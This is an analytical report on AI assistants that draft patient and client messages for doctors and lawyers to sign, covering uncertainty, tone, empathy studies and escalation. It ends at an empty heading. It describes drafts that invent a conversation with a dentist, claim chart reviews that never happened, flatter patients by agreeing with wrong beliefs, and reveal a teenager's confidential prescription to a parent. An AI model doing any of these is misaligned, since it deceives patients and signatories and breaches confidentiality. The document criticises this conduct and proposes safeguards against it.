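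It would be simpler to drop the exemption and require each message to name the person who checked it. Clinics might object less than they expect, since naming a checker could increase patients' trust. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment about AI devices, oversight by a health professional was among the facts that most increased trust. A careless doctor could still let a message go out unread under this rule. But "Dr. Lee checked this answer" is a specific claim, and a patient who received the wrong dose could ask the medical board to find out whether it was true.

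## Missing facts, uncertainty and claims made in the signatory's name

A drafting assistant can write "I have reviewed your scan" in a doctor's voice with no way of knowing whether it is true. Only the doctor can vouch for that claim. The assistant also has to write about facts it doesn't have. It can easily handle a missing fact by inventing it or by adding "may" to the sentence, but in both cases the signatory doesn't learn what is missing or who could supply it.

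### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a draft reads, "It may be fine to continue your medication." The "may" could mean that the assistant hasn't seen the latest prescription, that nobody has asked the patient about side effects, that the doctor hasn't decided, or that experts disagree. Each calls for a different response.

| What is uncertain | Example | What the assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
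| A fact the signatory knows but the assistant doesn't | The dose a doctor and patient agreed on Monday | A marked blank |
| A fact missing from the record | Whether a tenant kept the receipts for repairs | A question to the recipient |
| The signatory's own judgment | Whether a client should accept a settlement | A reviewer note |
| A question the field hasn't settled | How courts will interpret a new law | A hedge in the message |

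A marked blank is a labeled gap in the text, such as "[dose agreed on Monday]". A reviewer note is a comment to the signatory, kept separate from the message.

The assistant often can't tell whether a fact is missing from the record or only from its prompt, which may include little more than the last visit's note. If the prompt contains no potassium result, the clinic may not have run the test, or the software may not have passed the result on. Asking the patient for a result the clinic already has looks careless, so a blank is the better default for anything the office normally keeps on file. The signatory can look it up. Asking the recipient makes more sense for facts from outside the office, such as whether a patient takes ibuprofen for his back or what a landlord said on the phone.

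Missing information is not a negative finding. If a chart lists no allergies, "You have no allergies" claims too much, because the patient may never have been asked. "We have no allergies on file for you. Is that right?" is accurate, and the patient's reply will improve the chart.

The assistant should leave matters of judgment to the signatory and raise them in a separate note, because it can't know how confident the signatory is. A doctor choosing between two drugs might find the choice obvious or very close. The assistant can note that the chart supports either drug and ask which one the doctor prefers. If experts disagree, though, the assistant should say so in the message to the patient, because the doctor can't remove that uncertainty by thinking harder.

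### Keeping blanks and notes out of the sent message

Signatories can overlook blanks, as some doctors did with the question marks that transcriptionists had left in their dictated notes. Software can prevent this by blocking any message that still contains a blank, though the doctor could still fill it with a guess.

A signatory can ignore a reviewer note, so the draft should be safe to send even if nobody reads the note. If the draft includes a dose and the reminder to check the patient's kidney function first is in the note, a hurried doctor may send the message without checking, so the assistant should leave the dose blank.

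Notes to the signatory also need their own field, which the software never sends. A note to a lawyer might mention the lowest offer the client would accept, and a note to a doctor might say that a patient may not be taking his tablets. If such a note were in brackets at the top of the letter, it could be sent by mistake.

Notes take time to read, and doctors would probably stop reading them if every draft had one. A note is worth writing if the signatory has to make a decision, if two parts of the record conflict, or if the assistant has left something out on purpose. Reviewers struggle to notice omissions, so a line such as "This draft doesn't cover aftercare" may help, though only with omissions the assistant is aware of.

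### Why hedging every sentence fails

Hedges are useful when they are selective. A patient who sees "probably" in one sentence out of ten knows which part to be careful about, but learns nothing from the word if it appears in all ten. Blanket hedging also encourages signatories to delete hedges without thinking, including any that mattered.

The eye surgeons in the study by Sharma and colleagues complained about hedging in the AI drafts. "Patients want concrete, clear answers. AI is overly cautious and ambivalent," one said. The surgeon thought a patient who asks about swimming after cataract surgery should be told "no, not for the first month". The surgeons removed nearly every closing line that told the patient to consult a doctor, since the patient was already doing so. One answer to a question about taking blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery told the patient to follow the doctor's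 instructions carefully. It scored low for completeness.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, a June 2026 study, found that clinicians added hedges to AI-drafted visit notes more often than they removed them. The researchers compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final notes in University of California outpatient clinics. They matched similar sentences in 62,811 pairs of note sections and looked for 536 hedging terms in the words that clinicians had replaced. Three reviewers had labeled 386 of these terms as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral.

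| Hedging in the replaced text | Note sections |
|---|---|
| None before or after editing | 52,920 |
| Only after editing | 4,803 |
| Only before editing | 3,135 |
| Both before and after | 1,953 |

The researchers scored 3,440 sections as less certain after editing and 2,516 as more certain. The pattern held for both scribes but varied by specialty. Dermatologists shifted the text furthest toward uncertainty, while endocrinologists made it more certain on balance, perhaps because they more often have a lab value to rely on.

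When clinicians edited the AI's text, they added hedges mostly because they wrote more. They replaced text containing 6,990 hedges with text containing 10,381, an increase of 49%, but the new text was also 43% longer. The rate of hedging hardly changed, from about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after.

The scoring is also crude. The list of hedging terms includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. It counts "likely" as reducing certainty, and presumably "possibly" too, so changing "likely" to "possibly" would score zero. Yet that change clearly weakens the statement, and it was the most common swap, with 71 cases. Clinicians interviewed by the same team said that they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and that phrases such as "low suspicion" offer some legal protection. Clinicians therefore do seem to have a slight preference for more caution than the AI shows, at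 least in notes.

The Californian and Indian results are compatible because the texts had different purposes. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" in a visit note is warning the next doctor that the diagnosis is unconfirmed. The Sankara surgeons were answering routine patient questions to which they knew the answers. The California researchers recommend that tentative wording depend on whether the diagnosis is confirmed and what evidence supports it. The same rule would suit replies to patients, though their study didn't test any.

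A good hedge also makes clear what is uncertain and what would settle it. "Your cough may possibly be related to your medication" is of little use to the woman taking lisinopril. A better message would be "The lisinopril is probably causing your cough. If you still have it a month after changing drugs, we should look for another cause," which expresses the same doubt but also includes a plan. Earlier research cited in the California study suggests that patients can mistake unexplained uncertainty for indecision, while a clear and sympathetic explanation may strengthen their trust.

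### "I have reviewed your scan"

A doctor who signs "I recommend a different tablet" does recommend it, but a doctor's signature under "I have reviewed your scan" or a lawyer's under "I spoke with opposing counsel" doesn't make the statement true. The assistant can't confirm such statements from the record either. A log may show that the doctor opened the scan at 9:14, but not that the doctor looked at it properly, and a lawyer's phone call may not be recorded in the file.

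Promises are also risky because a doctor who signs "I will call you on Friday" commits to calling, perhaps without noticing. The assistant should leave a blank there unless the doctor has already agreed to call.

A false claim of this kind should be easier to catch than an invented test result, because the doctor knows without opening the chart whether he or she has looked at the scan. But the claim is also tempting to leave in. The patient hopes to hear it and is unlikely to find out that it is false, and a doctor who means to look at the scan that afternoon may feel that it is nearly true. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often drafts contain such claims or how often signatories leave them in.

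The assistant could be barred from writing claims about what the signatory has done, such as "I have looked at your scan", or it could include them only if the signatory ticks a box to confirm them. Suppose 100 drafts concern a scan, and the doctor has looked at the scan in 80 cases. If the assistant never writes the sentence and doctors add it themselves in half of those 80 cases, 40 patients don't learn that their doctor looked. With a box, doctors might tick correctly in all 80 cases but also tick out of habit in five of the other 20, and those five patients would get a false claim.

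Those figures are invented, and the number of habitual ticks matters most. A box draws attention to one claim, so doctors should miss fewer false claims than they would in a full page of text. But a doctor who sees the same box 30 times a day will soon tick it out of habit. A ticked box does record that the doctor confirmed the claim, which makes a false one harder to excuse, but that record helps whoever investigates a complaint more than it helps the patient.

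It is better for the assistant not to write such claims by default, because it can provide most of their value in other ways. "The radiologist's report describes a small nodule" can be checked and implies nothing about what the doctor did. If the doctor's own reading matters, the assistant can leave a blank for "[what you saw on the scan]". The doctor could still copy the radiologist's report into the blank, but that takes more thought than ticking a box. If the software can confirm that the doctor has sent a prescription, the assistant can safely write "I have sent your prescription" without a blank or a box.

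The default should change if the signatory supplies the claim. A lawyer who types "tell him I spoke with opposing counsel this morning" has vouched for the call, so the assistant can include it. If the file also contains an email from opposing counsel complaining that nobody has called, the assistant should point out the conflict in a reviewer note.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

The companies that make the underlying models publish documents describing how they want them to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes "principals", the people whose instructions Claude should follow, from other people whose interests it should consider. In a clinic, the company that built the drafting tool and the doctor using it would be principals, and the patient would not.

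*Claude's Constitution* says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and treat instructions inside a document or email as information rather than orders. The constitution also treats excessive caution as a real downside, which supports not hedging everything.

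OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new version means that models are truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. Models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, pay attention to the circumstances of the people affected and follow relevant professional norms.

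Two examples in OpenAI's new Model Spec concern messages written for a user. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal a pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other, which is about an angry email the user might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision.

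Deriving a rule about "I have reviewed your scan" from these statements takes some inference. Anthropic's ban on deception covers people Claude is interacting with, and a patient who reads a signed letter isn't obviously one of them. The constitution also has a category of "performative assertions". Mowshowitz's examples in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* are playing devil's advocate or another character. Someone could argue that a draft in a doctor's voice is also a performance.

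That argument is weak, because a performance is honest only if the audience knows it is one, and the patient will take the sentence as a sincere statement by her doctor. The negotiation example is closer, since there too Claude works for one person while another relies on what it writes. It suggests that a settlement letter may argue hard for the client but shouldn't include facts the assistant made up, and that a portal draft shouldn't invent something the doctor did.

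OpenAI's definition of honesty covers what the model itself knows and does, so it clearly supports marking missing facts, but it supports a ban on inventing the doctor's actions only indirectly, through professional norms and concern for the people affected. We can also infer from the angry email that an assistant with doubts about a lawyer's harsh demand should put them in a reviewer note instead of quietly softening the letter. The pregnancy example suggests that a draft should leave out private details from the chart that the recipient doesn't need.

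OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also list an August clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises and a new section, added the same month, called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) gave wrong medication doses as an example of an execution error and listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage. Putting "approximately" before a doubtful dose shouldn't count as expressing uncertainty in a drafted message.

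A hospital can't rely on these documents as evidence of how a product behaves. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The hospital could test the drafting tool by giving it 100 invented messages about scans that nobody has opened and counting how many drafts claim that the doctor reviewed the scan.

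### A tooth extraction on a blood thinner

Suppose a 71-year-old man takes Eliquis, a blood thinner, because he has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. On Wednesday he writes through the patient portal that a dentist will pull one of his teeth on Thursday of next week. The dentist told him to ask his doctor about the Eliquis, and he wants to know whether to stop taking it.

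He saw his doctor on Monday, but the note from that visit isn't in the chart yet. The medication list from March shows 5 mg twice a day, prescribed by his cardiologist. His last kidney test was 14 months ago, and there is nothing from the dentist.

For a simple extraction, the usual advice is to keep taking the drug. A dentist can generally control bleeding from the socket with pressure or stitches, while stopping the drug raises the risk of a stroke. Practice varies more when a dentist removes several teeth.

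A poor draft might read:

> Thank you for reaching out! I have reviewed your chart and spoken with your dentist. Blood thinners may increase the risk of bleeding during dental procedures. It may be advisable to stop Eliquis for a few days beforehand, although this can vary depending on individual factors. Your recent kidney tests were normal. Please consult your doctor before making any changes.

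The draft includes an invented conversation with the dentist and a chart review that may not have happened. It hedges the fact that blood thinners increase bleeding, and it calls a 14-month-old test recent. Its last line tells the man to ask the same person he has just asked. The sentence about stopping Eliquis is the worst, because even with the "may," he could reasonably take it as permission to stop.

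A better draft would be:

> Please don't stop Eliquis on your own. It lowers your risk of a stroke, and most people can keep taking it when a dentist removes one tooth. For now, keep taking [dose agreed on Monday]. Please reply by Friday to tell me how many teeth the dentist is removing, whether you take aspirin, ibuprofen or anything else that can increase bleeding, and whether you have ever bled heavily after dental work. If the dentist plans to remove several teeth, the dentist and I would need to agree on a plan first, because some dentists ask patients to skip or delay a dose on the morning of the procedure.

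The reviewer note, in its own field, would read:

> Monday's visit note isn't in the chart. Did you change the Eliquis? The March list has 5 mg twice a day. His cardiologist prescribes the Eliquis, and his last kidney test was 14 months ago. Are you comfortable advising him to continue, or do you want to ask the cardiologist first? The draft leaves out aftercare because the dentist normally covers it.

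The dose is left blank for the doctor, who knows what happened on Monday, and the software won't send the message until it is filled in. Only the patient or the dentist can supply the details about the extraction, so the draft includes a question for the patient. The note leaves the decision about involving the cardiologist to the doctor. The only hedge the patient reads is about removing several teeth, where practice varies.

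If the doctor fills in the dose but ignores the rest of the note, the patient still gets the usual advice for a single extraction. The bigger risk is that he never answers the questions and the dentist turns out to be removing four teeth. If he hasn't replied by Monday, someone at the clinic should call him.

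## Tone, length and the signatory's own voice

The better draft about Eliquis opens with "Please don't stop Eliquis on your own." It doesn't thank the patient for writing or mention that he may be worried. Readers scoring the drafts for empathy could easily rank it below the poor draft, which was friendlier but might have led to a stroke.

### What an empathy score measures

*Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes* defines empathy as the ability to understand another person's feelings and experiences and respond to them appropriately. Researchers who study messages usually just ask readers for an impression. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies. One asked, "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" and another asked about "the empathy or bedside manner provided".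 Only one study used a validated questionnaire, and the raters stood in for the patients who had asked the questions.

Suppose a father writes that his daughter has surgery on Thursday and asks whether he can stay with her until she is asleep. "I completely understand how stressful this must be, and we are here for you" is warm but doesn't answer his question. "Yes, you can hold her hand until she's asleep, and a nurse will fetch you when she wakes" has almost no warm words, but it answers what he asked. Neither reply shows how much the surgeon cares, because a surgeon who was worried about the girl could have sent the first and one who barely remembers her could have sent the second.

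Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 of the studies and found that AI replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than professionals' replies, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Length may explain part of this difference. In one study, ChatGPT's full-length answers scored higher than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers did not score significantly higher.

### Polite drafts that miss the point

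In the fall of 2023, 16 primary care physicians affiliated with New York University (NYU) reviewed 344 pairs of patient messages and replies without knowing who had written each reply. GPT-4 had drafted 175 of the replies and clinic staff had written the other 169. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, report these averages:

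| | GPT-4 | Clinic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information, out of 5 | 3.53 | 3.41 |
| Communication, out of 5 | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Usable replies marked as empathetic | 37% | 16% |
| Length in words | 91 | 65 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.1 | 6.5 |

The differences in information quality and length could be due to chance. The information score combined accuracy, completeness and relevance. The empathy figures come from a box physicians could tick to explain why a reply was usable, so they don't cover the replies physicians rejected.

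The physicians also disagreed with one another when several of them scored the same reply for communication. Their agreement was only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect. Of the replies that scored badly for communication, 40 were written by staff and 27 by GPT-4. The physicians faulted the tone of 18 of these staff replies but only three of GPT-4's. They called 13 of GPT-4's replies too wordy, compared with seven of the staff's.

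*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, 2025) describes a more specific test at Ohio State University. Two primary care physicians checked 201 GPT-3.5 drafts against a standard framework for communicating with patients. They recorded where each draft met a goal and where it fell short, and a draft could do both.

| Goal | Drafts that met it | Drafts that fell short |
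|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 (43%) | 35 (17%) |
| Arranging next steps | 73 (36%) | 39 (19%) |
| Gathering information | 43 (21%) | 60 (30%) |
| Giving information | 43 (21%) | 89 (44%) |
| Responding to emotion | 9 (4%) | 17 (8%) |

Drafts built rapport with phrases such as "I appreciate your update", which suit almost any message. Responding to emotion requires noticing what the particular patient feels, and the drafts failed at it about twice as often as they succeeded. One draft ignored a patient's description of long-standing distress about a condition. Another answered a question about donating a kidney with information about donating blood.

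The percentages for emotion are low because the physicians scored a goal only when it was relevant, so the result is based on at most 26 drafts. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and it was given little of the chart.

Later studies also found that drafts could sound kind without being useful. In the Dartmouth project, Seegmiller and colleagues found expressions of empathy in 94% of the small models' unadapted drafts and 85% of clinicians' replies, though the models rarely asked patients about their symptoms. At Mayo Clinic, reviewers noted that some of Epic's drafts reassured patients without answering their questions.

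Even Mayo's own systems, which scored higher for empathy, made mistakes. One Gemini draft to a patient included an unnecessary instruction to fast before a blood test for prostate cancer. Cao and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about empathy (weighted kappa 0.61) than about correctness (0.25). A hospital that chooses a drafting assistant by its ratings may therefore get a more reliable measure of tone than of accuracy.

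### Warmth, length and plain words

Guo and colleagues found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' replies, and warm phrases can easily add length. But a draft can be both warm and short. For example, "Three weeks of coughing sounds exhausting" is six words long and responds to what the patient described.

Plain wording can also conflict with precision. The reading grades in the NYU study come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

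grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The formula measures only the length of words and sentences. Here are three ways to prepare a patient for a colonoscopy:

| Instruction | Grade |
|---|---|
| Please discontinue iron supplements seven days prior to the procedure but continue your blood pressure medication. | 14 |
| Stop your tablets before the test. | 2 |
| Stop your iron tablets a week before the test. Keep taking your blood pressure tablets. | 4 |

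The second version has the best score but gives the worst advice, because the patient may also stop taking the blood pressure tablets. The third keeps all necessary information and is still well below the sixth-grade reading level recommended in the United States. An assistant should therefore shorten words and sentences first, and remove facts only if the patient doesn't need them.

AI-written clinic letters often exceed the recommended sixth-grade reading level. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of studies on such letters, includes four studies in which AI wrote new letters. In the three without a human comparison, none of the letters met the recommendation.

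### Sympathy without agreement

A mother writes that her son has had a cold for three days, that neither of them has slept, and that he needs antibiotics. The replies "You must both be worn out" and "You're right, he needs something stronger" are both sympathetic, but the second agrees with a mistake, because antibiotics don't work against colds.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate. They rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style, trained five models on them, and asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the person asking said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. Three of the models were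 also trained on cold, concise answers, and those versions mostly did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth itself is the likely cause.

The warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, so shortening a draft won't necessarily remove this problem. The experiment used quiz and exam questions, and hospitals usually ask for warmth in a prompt instead of retraining a model, but Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that prompting can have a similar effect. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* also reports that replies rated more empathetic were sometimes further from scientific consensus and potentially more harmful.

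The assistant should sympathize with the feeling and answer the claim separately: "Three nights without sleep is hard on both of you. Antibiotics won't help, because they don't work against the viruses that cause colds."

### Apologies and threats in legal letters

Changing the tone of a legal letter can change its legal effect. Suppose a landlord can end a lease only after giving the tenant written notice to pay within 14 days. "Pay the $6,000 by June 14 or the lease will end" may count as notice. If the lawyer asks for something friendlier and the assistant writes "We hope you can bring your account up to date soon", the landlord may have to give notice again.

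A harsher draft can also create legal problems. Declaring a contract over can be a breach if the client had no right to end it. California's rules of professional conduct forbid lawyers from threatening criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

Clients worry that an apology will count as an admission. In England and Wales, under Part 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not "of itself" amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty. But the other side can still use facts stated in the apology. For example, "We are sorry we ignored your warning about the leak" states that a warning was ignored, which "We are sorry about the leak" does not.

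The UK government has acknowledged that this protection doesn't mention vicarious liability, an organization's responsibility for wrongs its staff commit. Legal Futures' *Government reviews role of apologies in civil litigation* quotes a justice minister, Lord Bellamy, describing a general view that the law has had very little impact because people still fear admitting liability. Many American states similarly protect a doctor's expression of sympathy, but not an admission of fault.

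An assistant that edits a legal letter for tone should use the reviewer note to list any apology, deadline or threat it has added, removed or reworded. The lawyer can then decide whether the friendlier wording still serves its purpose.

### Copying the signatory's style

An assistant that can read a doctor's old messages can learn to write like that doctor, which should reduce editing. Physicians in the NYU study could give "does not sound like me" as a reason for rejecting a draft. Clinicians in Stanford's pilot complained of a "robotic" tone, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*. One standard style is unlikely to please everyone, since even a reply written by one clinician makes a poor draft for another.

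Imitating the signatory's usual style also keeps the relationship consistent. If a doctor who has always answered in one line suddenly sends three warm paragraphs, the patient may worry that the blood test found something serious.

But that sudden change is also one of the few clues that the doctor may not have written the message, or even read it. Strangers are poor at recognizing AI text, but a patient with 15 years of her doctor's messages has a better chance. Imitating the doctor's style removes that advantage. It may also make the doctor less careful, because people are less likely to question a sentence that sounds like their own. And if the doctor often writes "I had a look at your scan", the AI may include that sentence in a draft when nobody has looked.

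It seems reasonable for the assistant to copy a doctor's usual length, greeting and formality if the clinic has evidence that its doctors read the drafts. The assistant shouldn't add a joke or ask after the patient's dog, even if the doctor often does. Patients take such remarks as signs of personal attention, and they are good evidence of it only if the doctor adds them. Some drafts will seem a little colder as a result, but doctors can quickly add these remarks themselves.

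### Two replies to a widow

In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University sent its community an email calling the shootings "a tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other". Three people signed it, and small print at the bottom credited ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

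CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* reports that many readers criticized the email as impersonal. An associate dean who signed it apologized the next day and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment", according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). The small print made the email's origin obvious, but the email's opening would have suited almost any shooting.

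The same problem can arise in a private message. Suppose Mrs. Novak writes to her late husband's doctor: "Peter died on Sunday. Thank you for looking after him. I keep thinking I should have brought him in sooner." A generic draft might read:

> Dear Mrs. Novak, I am deeply saddened to learn of the loss of your beloved husband. No words can ease the pain you must be feeling. Please know that there was nothing you could have done. He was cherished by our whole team and will be greatly missed.

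A draft limited to what the doctor could sincerely adopt might read:

> Dear Mrs. Novak, I'm sorry that Peter has died. Thank you for writing to tell me. [Something you remember about him.] You came with him to every appointment this spring, and your notes on his symptoms helped us adjust his medicines. You wrote that you should have brought him in sooner. If you would like to go over what happened, please call me at [direct number].

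The generic draft might well score higher for empathy because it uses more emotional language. But it includes claims about how the doctor and the whole team feel, which the assistant can't know. "There was nothing you could have done" is also a medical judgment and may be false.

In the second draft, the details about the appointments and notes come from the chart. A doctor doesn't have to be grieving to mean "I'm sorry that Peter has died." If the doctor remembers nothing particular about Peter, they can delete the first blank and the rest will still be true. If they know that coming in sooner would have made no difference, they can add that.

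The second draft roughly follows the advice that Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay gave doctors for a trial in 22 French intensive care units (*Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families*, 2016). Each doctor was to write a short letter by hand that mentioned the person who had died by name, recognized what the relative was going through, offered help and expressed sympathy.

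The letters didn't ease relatives' grief and may have made things worse. Six months after the death, 52% of the relatives assigned a letter had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 37% of the others. Gratitude for a letter is poor evidence that it helped. Of the 55 relatives in the letter group who gave feedback, 50 thanked the doctor and none complained about the letter, according to The Bottom Line, a site that reviews intensive care research.

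*It Was the Only Thing I Could Hold Onto, But…* (2017) draws on 52 interviews with relatives who had received the letters. They said they felt supported, but the letters could also make them relive the trauma and notice that no further help was coming. Those relatives had not asked for a letter, whereas Mrs. Novak wrote first and probably expects an answer. Her doctor should offer to go over what happened only if someone who knew Peter's case will have time to take the call.

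## Messages that need a person, a call or a faster channel

Mrs. Novak can wait a day for her doctor's reply. If she had written that she saw no point in going on without Peter, someone would need to phone her that evening, because even a kind draft wouldn't help her while it waited in the inbox.

Escalation means passing a matter to a person or a faster channel instead of answering it by message. A drafting assistant can escalate in four ways, and each can fail if used alone.

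| Form of escalation | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the message for the signatory | It moves to the top of the inbox | The signatory is asleep or on leave |
| Route it to someone else | An on-call nurse or a colleague receives it | That person doesn't know the case |
| Tell the recipient to seek help now | The patient reads "call 911" | The instruction is in a draft nobody has sent |
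| Decline to draft | The reply box stays empty | Nobody notices |

A man with chest pain should see an instruction to call 911 at once, and a nurse should also phone to check that he has done it.

### How a good draft can delay help

Suppose a patient describes a dangerous symptom at 9 p.m. on Friday and the software drafts a reply a minute later. The patient won't see the draft until the doctor sends it. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, give two to three business days as an example of how long clinicians may take to get through their messages. If the draft correctly says "go to the emergency room now" and the doctor sends it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the advice arrives 60 hours after the patient wrote.

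A finished draft can also make the message it answers look as if someone has already dealt with it. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* reports that at Mass General Brigham, nurses, medical assistants and administrative staff typically screen messages before the doctor sees them. An administrative worker who sees a calm, competent reply beside a message may reasonably assume the problem is routine.

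Clinics can't count on patients to choose the right channel. Guo and colleagues report that patients are unsure what counts as a "non-urgent" message. At the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, patients' urgency labels were right 44% of the time, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. The group's sorting software was right 81% of the time in an analysis of more than 3 million messages. Response time for the most serious messages fell from 22 hours to five.

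The group also set up a central team of clinicians to answer messages, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. Five hours is still far too long to wait during a heart attack. A flag therefore needs to come with an instruction that the patient sees immediately, before anyone reviews the message. The portal could show a fixed text as soon as the patient describes chest pain: "Call 911 now. Nobody may read this message until Monday." A clinician would approve the wording once, as with the flu-shot letter.

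*Intuitive AI portal “drives” patients where they need to go* (Lubell, 2026) reports that the same medical group has built a tool that lets patients describe their needs in their own words and directs them to suitable care.

### What should trigger escalation

| Trigger | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous symptoms | "My lips have felt thick since I took the lisinopril." | Show the emergency instruction and alert the on-call nurse |
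| Suicidal statement | "You can cancel my refills. I won't need them." | Show a crisis line number and get a trained person to call now |
| Question that needs an examination | "Is this lump anything to worry about?" | Draft an offer of a prompt appointment, with no opinion on the lump |
| Bad news | "My biopsy report says carcinoma. What is that?" | Leave the reply blank and ask the doctor to call today |
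| Complaint or threatened claim | "You missed my broken wrist. I'm calling a lawyer." | Route it to whoever handles complaints, and to a clinician |
| Legal deadline | "These court papers came three weeks ago. No rush." | Flag the date, and alert a colleague if the lawyer is away |
| Conflict of interest | "I want to sue Harper Foods," sent to Harper's own law firm | Leave the reply blank and alert whoever checks for conflicts |
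| Doubt about who is writing | "Does she still need the tablets?", sent from a teenager's account | Leave out confidential facts and write a reviewer note |

Several of these messages contain no alarming words. The patient who cancels his refills may have changed pharmacies, but someone has to ask him. The client with the court papers sounds relaxed, yet a defendant in an American federal court usually has 21 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so the deadline could be today. The assistant should forward the client's exact words to a lawyer. It shouldn't tell the client how much time is left, because that depends on how and when the papers arrived.

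A complaint often also contains a medical problem. If a clinic sends a patient's complaint about a wrist only to its insurer, nobody may treat the wrist. A standard draft is also a poor reply to an angry message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Baxter and colleagues of 50 negative patient messages, in which GPT-3.5's replies were about three times as long as clinicians' and could escalate emotional conversations. Better prompts fixed some of these problems.

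A call is better than a message for bad news, even if the draft explains "carcinoma" well, because the patient will probably ask about her own chances next and shouldn't have to wait two days for each answer. If the doctor can't call until the evening, a one-line message giving the time of the call is better than no message.

A conflict of interest can do damage before anyone replies. An assistant that searches the firm's files for background could put Harper's confidential information into a draft addressed to Harper's opponent. A reply asking for more details could also elicit confidential information that forces the firm to withdraw from the case. The assistant should therefore stop before it searches the files.

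### When the writer may not be the patient

Some early drafting tools skipped messages from registered proxies, such as parents with their own login. This doesn't exclude messages that parents send through their child's login. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* examined 3,429 adolescents' accounts at three academic institutions and found that guardians had used more than half of the accounts that had sent messages.

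Suppose a mother writes from her 15-year-old daughter's account: "She keeps getting headaches. Could it be something she's taking?" The chart lists a birth control pill that the daughter obtained confidentially. A medically sensible draft would mention the pill and so reveal it to the mother. Every American state lets minors consent to some kinds of care, and minors have privacy rights over the related records.

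Gabriel Tse and colleagues at Stanford tested how often this happens, using 300 messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. According to Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024), proxies wrote 213 of the messages, and it was unclear who wrote another 52. (Healio says patients wrote 25, but 35 would match its figure of 12% and bring the total to 300.) The AI correctly identified 76% of the proxy writers. In two cases, under 1% of the total, its reply gave a caregiver confidential information they hadn't asked for.

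Two cases in 300 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.4%. At the observed rate, a children's hospital with 1,000 such messages a week would get about seven of these drafts. A pediatrician might catch them, but only by realizing that a parent was writing.

The AI can do better at recognizing parents. Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, also used messages from Stanford's children's hospital. They instructed GPT-4 to identify each message's author as well as draft a reply. It recognized 98% of 1,500 messages from guardians, but mistook 11% of the adolescents' own messages for a guardian's. The explicit instruction may explain much of the improvement over 76%, though the two studies used different messages and prompts.

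Even that version missed about 26 guardians. A safer rule is that drafts sent to an adolescent's account never mention a confidential item unless the writer mentioned it first. The doctor can learn about the pill from the reviewer note and speak to the daughter privately.

Adults share logins too. *Care Partner Engagement in Secure Messaging Between Patients With Diabetes* used software to find messages written by someone other than the patient, based on clues such as third-person pronouns and "I am writing on behalf of". But a husband who writes "I" while logged in as his wife leaves no such clue, and he could be helping her or checking up on her.

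### How well software detects urgent messages

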